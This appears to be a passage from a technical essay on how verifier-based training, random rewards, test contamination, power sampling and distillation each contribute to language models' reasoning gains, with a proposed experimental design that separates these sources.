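Another explanation, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, is that the Qwen models had seen the test problems. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

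They then repeated the random-reward experiment on their newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. Shao and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern on AIME 2025, which was also new to the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

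Memorized answers and useful habits are hard to separate in these results. Shao and colleagues ran or cited tests in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on familiar problems with different numbers, which it couldn't have done by recalling memorized answers. But it stopped writing code when they put the same problem into a different story. It may have memorized ways of handling certain kinds of question as well as particular answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account by identifying layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling leaked answers. However, the study counts any question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could include questions it had learned to solve.

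Some of the measured gain from training came from testing the base model with a poor prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in standard markers, sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so much of the apparent benefit of training was a return to the accuracy the models already had without it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat a base model with a standard good prompt before the training is credited with better reasoning.

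Without these controls, a developer might have attributed all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's amortized gain, 29.1 points with correct rewards, to knowledge from the answer key. Subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 points. This is only a rough estimate of what the correct verdicts added, because the two kinds of training work differently. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first and then fell as it became more accurate in plain language, which didn't happen with random rewards. For OLMo2-7B, the same subtraction leaves essentially the whole gain, so the verifier's contribution also depends on the model.

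### Sampling the base model without an outside verifier

Another control uses no training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changes how answers are drawn from a base model, using only the model's own probabilities. It samples from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to some power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This makes likely answers more likely and nearly eliminates unlikely ones.

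Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. In the earlier example, a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power increases the chance of starting with A to 84%. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power instead gives the single B answer 99.5%, because it started at 40% and each A answer started at 6%. The power distribution favors first steps that lead to one likely answer over first steps that lead to many unlikely ones.

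Computing the power distribution exactly would require comparing every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly propose a change to a sample and use the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the change. The model's own probabilities serve as the verifier here, as in the theory of sharpening. Karan and Du report that a single answer drawn this way was about as accurate as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate. Later methods such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) use the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

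The base model received no verdicts and no new training data, so any accuracy it gained must have come from information already in its weights. If a trained model reaches the same accuracy, its higher score alone can't show that training on the verifier's choices taught it how to solve the problems. The training may only have made the model more likely to give the better answers it could already produce.

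Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two models know the same things, since they could be solving different problems. Memorized solutions tend to have high probabilities, so power sampling could benefit from leaked test problems, as training with random rewards seems to. Comparing the two methods problem by problem on newly written questions would address both doubts.

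## How distillation adds knowledge from a third source

If a generator wrote its own training solutions and then does well without the verifier, it either had the knowledge already or got it from the verifier's choices. In many experiments, though, the training data came from something else. The chess networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and language models often train on solutions from a program, a person or a stronger model. Such data can add knowledge that neither the generator nor the verifier had, and the rise in accuracy without the verifier looks the same whichever source caused it.

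Training data has an author, which writes the candidate solutions, and a selector, which decides which ones to keep. The table orders authors roughly by how much knowledge they can add.

| Author of the solutions | What can enter the weights besides the selector's choices |
|---|---|
| The generator, sampling normally | The choice of problems and any worked examples in the prompt |
| The generator, using long search | Earlier verdicts that shaped the search |
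| The generator, with the answer as a hint | The answer itself |
| A classic algorithm | Solutions to problems the generator can't solve |
| A stronger model or a person | New facts, methods and habits of reasoning |

### The generator's own samples

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest case with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model. They sampled 256 answers to each of 7,500 training problems, kept up to eight correct ones per problem, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points on the training problems but by only 0.8 points on 500 test problems, from 62.6% to 63.4%.

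Repeating the cycle can achieve much more. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) starts with a code-writing model already trained with supervision and runs three rounds of sampling, strict checking and fine-tuning. On 25 tasks from four held-out families, the share of programs that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. The first round added only 4.9 points, so results from a single round may understate how much a model can learn from a checker's choices. Training didn't narrow the model's range, since the share of tasks it solved within 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%.

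As with sharpening, the selector doesn't have to add outside information. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee (2026) had models answer questions without an answer key, judge their own answers in several stages, and train on the ones they accepted. In most settings, a single call to the tuned model did better than a comparison method that used extra computation only at test time.

Even in these experiments, people chose the questions and often provided worked examples too, so some knowledge came from outside the model. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the sampling prompt for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, included ten questions with written explanations. Keeping worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning as well as sampling raised accuracy from 60.9% to 68.8%.

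### Samples found by long search

*Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares training on plain samples with training on the results of tree search. In the paper's main search method, the model proposes next steps and rates whether each can still lead to the target, as "sure" (scored 1), "likely" (0.1) or "impossible" (0.0001). The search continues from the few steps with the highest scores. The model also judges the finished chains, so it acts as its own verifier throughout.

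On the Game of 24, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model solved 6% of the test puzzles alone and 28% with this search. Ni and colleagues then ran two kinds of tree search on the training puzzles and fine-tuned the model on the chains that passed an exact checker. The tuned model solved 13.2% of the test puzzles alone, a retained share of 33%. Although search did better at test time, plain samples that passed the same checker were better training data. The model tuned on them solved 28.2%, a retained share of 101%. A likely reason is that plain sampling had solved 93% of the training puzzles and tree search only 69%.

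When a learned value model guides a long search, the solutions also reflect all the verdicts that trained it.

Reinforcement learning against a checker has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues trained their base model this way on the same problems, raising its test accuracy to 74.8%. They then sampled answers from the trained version, filtered them as before, and fine-tuned the original base model on them. Its test accuracy rose by 11.6 points, compared with 0.8 points when it was fine-tuned on its own answers. Both sets of answers passed the same filter and neither came from an outside author, so the difference probably comes from the checker's many verdicts during reinforcement learning.

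Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produced good answers that the base model could not write. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because the base model might already write such answers occasionally, as a small part of its correct samples.

### Samples written with the answer as a hint

STaR can also produce training examples from problems that the generator fails. Zelikman and colleagues show the generator the correct answer and ask for the reasoning, a step they call rationalization. For the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", for example, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct among five options. They then remove this hint from the prompt and fine-tune the generator as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

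The checker can do little to filter these examples, because a model that copies the marked option will pass. The hint also reveals more of the answer key than a verdict of "wrong" does, because it identifies the right option instead of ruling out one of the five.

With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but the model had used hints to produce reasoning for just 0.5% of the training problems (about 37). When the researchers left the worked examples out of fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, rationalization added 9.0 points instead of 3.7, so the hints and the worked examples seem to have provided some of the same help.

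Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, uses a separate model to write from hints. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning on Countdown. A copy of it, the inverse model, learned to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the puzzle and the answer. With ordinary training alone, the copy tended to ignore the answer, so Korman also trained it to give the generator's reasoning a higher probability when the attached answer was right than when it was wrong.

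The inverse model then wrote reasoning for 40,000 new puzzles with known answers. Korman kept a piece of reasoning only if the generator reached the correct answer after reading it. The table shows results on hard test puzzles, which the starting generator solved in at most 25% of attempts.

| Further training on the new puzzles | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 64% |
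| Own samples that passed the checker | 13% | 75% |
| Reasoning written from the answer | 19% | 85% |
| More reinforcement learning | 23% | 79% |

With the hints, training on selected samples raised single-attempt accuracy by 11 points instead of 5. The hints helped most with coverage, probably because they provided training examples for puzzles the generator couldn't solve. The generator had failed all 32 attempts on 17% of the new puzzles, and the inverse model wrote usable reasoning for 30% of those. But reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy without hints, so a gain of this size doesn't prove that hints were necessary.

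How much a hint reveals depends on the task. In Countdown, the answer is a complete arithmetic expression. Identifying one of the 1,152 possible paths takes about ten bits, so the hint contains most of the solution. The answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number, which reveals much less about the method. On GSM8K, training on hint-based reasoning beat training on selected samples by at most 3 points on hard problems. Training only on hint-based reasoning also lowered single-attempt accuracy over all problems from 82% to 76%.

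Korman also used the inverse model as a verifier. It scores a solution by how probable the generator's reasoning is, given its answer. Korman tested it on problems where 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, it picked a right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, the figures were 76.5% and 75.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

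The same model can therefore write the training data and also serve as the verifier at test time. If a developer trains a generator on that model's text and then stops using the model as a verifier, the generator still benefits from the text. A high retained share would then not show that the generator had learned from the verifier's choices.

An experiment with an image generator suggests that selection may contribute little when the model is given corrections. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) trains the model using corrective prompts, which are revised instructions for improving an image. The usual procedure generates a new image from each correction and keeps the correction only if the image passes a test. The model's main score rose from 13.45 to 39.37 with this test and to 37.94 without it. The test therefore accounts for about 6% of the gain, although each version was trained only once, and the version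 without the test was ahead at some earlier points.

### Solutions from a classic algorithm

For Countdown, Ni and colleagues also used solutions from two search programs rather than a language model. Depth-first search follows one sequence of steps to the end before going back to try another, while breadth-first search tries the options at each step before going deeper. Both programs used a calculator, a check for the target number, and rules for skipping unpromising steps. Together they solved 86.2% of 500,000 training puzzles, while the language model had solved 37.6% with up to 27 samples per puzzle.

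The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 test puzzles whose targets did not appear in training.

| Generator | Search at test | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.2% |
| Base | Tree search | 25.0% |
| Tuned on its own reasoning | None | 33.5% |
| Tuned on the solvers' chains | None | 57.1% |

The retained share is 145% for the model's own reasoning and 271% for the solvers' chains. Both exceed 100%, so beating the search isn't enough to show that a third source contributed. The search was also a weak baseline because it relied on the model's own ratings, whereas an exact checker selected the training data.

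Best-of-N with the exact checker would be a fairer standard. Ni and colleagues don't report it for the test puzzles, but judging from the training puzzles, 27 samples would probably solve roughly 38%. By that standard, the retained share is about 87% for the model's own reasoning and 162% for the solvers' chains. These estimates are rough, but they fit the idea that the solvers added something the model's own samples lacked.

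The figure for the model's own reasoning also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. The 33.5% in the paper's summary comes from a rate of 0.000005. At a fifth of that rate, the model solved 24.7%, about the same as the original search. Both runs included the method's "forgetting" term, which lowers the probability of failed chains. Without it, the model solved 32.5% at the higher rate and 24.7% at the lower one, so the term made little difference here.

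Training on the solvers' chains led to a score 23.6 points higher than training on the model's own reasoning. But the solvers' chains also covered more than twice as many puzzles, and there were more of them (614,000 compared with 428,000), so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a solver's chain helps more than training on the model's own chain for the same puzzle.

The solvers also encoded little about Countdown beyond its rules. A developer could have collected similar data by listing all 1,152 paths for each puzzle and running the exact checker on them. The solvers mainly contributed computation, which turned the rules into solutions before training. When a task is small enough to list every candidate, a checker is enough to build a solver, so the distinction between author and selector matters less.

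Training for single attempts badly damaged later tree search when Ni and colleagues fine-tuned the model at the higher learning rate on a mixture of its own reasoning and the solvers' chains. The model then solved 55.4% of the puzzles alone but only 2.4% with tree search, a residual gain of −53 points. With the forgetting term, it solved 57.4% alone and none with tree search. Training at the lower rate on the model's own reasoning did much less harm. Tree search solved 22.2% without the forgetting term and 28.6% with it, compared with 25.0% before training.

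Ni and colleagues suggest that training on finished chains weakens the model's ability to rate partial ones. If so, fine-tuning made the verifier worse as well as changing the generator, so conditions B and D used different verifiers. An exact checker might therefore still help the tuned model, even though the residual gain was negative.

### Solutions from a stronger model or a person

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with direct training on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. The other was only fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

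| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on AIME with one attempt than the other model did with a majority vote over 64. It needed no verifier, but the solutions it was trained on reflected both what DeepSeek-R1 had learned in pretraining and the verdicts from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the distilled model's score how much each contributed.

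A base model may also have learned from other models before the experiment begins, because recent pretraining data can include worked solutions from reasoning models. The generator's own samples would then partly reflect a stronger model's work. To avoid this, the DeepSeek researchers repeated the direct training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. Large gains from reinforcement learning therefore don't depend on such data, although the test doesn't compare this model with a distilled one.

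Researchers disagree about what a stronger teacher adds. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It surpassed its base model even when both had many attempts, unlike models trained by reinforcement learning. They attribute this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also emphasizes how the student reasons. It reports that distillation on a small number of examples beat reinforcement learning from the same base model, and that the distilled model more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress.

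Kim and colleagues instead argue that wider coverage requires new knowledge. They trained a model on a teacher's answers only to questions that the base model could already solve in some of its attempts. This improved single-attempt accuracy but not the range of questions the model could solve. DeepSeek's own distilled model, trained on all 800,000 examples, improved on both. However, its wider range could partly come from the amount and variety of its training data, rather than from new knowledge alone.

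Demonstrations can also outperform reinforcement learning when both draw on the same knowledge. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built tasks about diagnosing failed AI training runs. The model reads settings and log excerpts, identifies the fault, calculates related quantities and corrects the settings. A program gives partial credit for each part, so the scores are average credit rather than the share of tasks solved.

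In a pilot test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one pass over 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score on 200 hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning raised it only to 0.314. The same software generated the demonstrations and could recalculate the correct answers for grading, so neither method had a better-informed source. The demonstrations gave the model complete answers, while reinforcement learning gave it only scores for its own attempts.

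Fifteen steps is very little training, so Sagtani and Garg repeated the test with 60.

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with new wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Even 60 steps is a short run, since the DeepSeek comparison used more than 10,000. At 16 problems per step, the model practiced on 960 problems, fewer than in one pass over the demonstrations, and the learning rate was deliberately low. The results show that the model learned this task much faster from demonstrations, but they don't show how far it would get with a long run of reinforcement learning.

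Reinforcement learning after the demonstrations added almost nothing, perhaps because the remaining errors were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where the model still lost credit, all three of its test answers got the same score, and GRPO can't learn from equal scores. A developer who measured only the complete procedure would see a gain of about 52 points and might credit the verifier-based stage with much of it.

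### A design that separates the sources

To separate these sources, an experiment has to vary the author and the selector independently. A developer could collect candidate solutions to the same problems from the generator, the generator with answer hints, a classic solver and a stronger model. Each collection should include failures, such as a solver's dead ends, so that the selector has something to remove. The developer then makes two training sets of the same size from each collection, one with the verifier's choices and one with random choices.

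Suppose this gives the following gains in accuracy without the verifier, in percentage points. The figures are invented.

| Author | Random selection | Verifier's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 1 | 8 |
| Stronger model | 12 | 20 |

Selecting samples with the verifier instead of at random adds 7 points when the samples come from the generator and 8 when they come from the stronger model. Using the stronger model's samples instead of the generator's own adds 11 or 12 points. Training on a random selection of the generator's own samples adds 1 point, which measures the effect of training itself. The experiments with random rewards showed that this effect can be large. A developer who tested only training on the stronger model's samples, selected by the verifier, would see a 20-point gain and couldn't tell that most of it came from using the stronger model.

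For a fair comparison, the developer should start with problems that every author has solved correctly and use the same number of solutions per problem from each author. Stronger models may write longer solutions, so the total amount of text should match too. A separate training set can then add the problems that only the outside author solved. For Countdown, this would show how much of the solvers' 23.6-point advantage came from covering more puzzles.

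The experiment should measure all four conditions on held-out prompts. A and B need only one measurement because every version starts from the same base generator, but C and D need one for each tuned generator. The verifier should be the same in training and testing, unlike in the robot experiment, where the training runs also had to pass a success check. It should also be a separate model or program that fine-tuning can't change. Otherwise, as with Countdown tree search, a lower score in condition D could come from a damaged verifier.

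The developer should choose the learning rate separately for each training set, using a third group of problems, and repeat each run several times. Four authors, two selectors and three repeats make 24 final training runs. This need not be expensive for small models, since Sagtani and Garg spent $8.69 on computing for their entire study.
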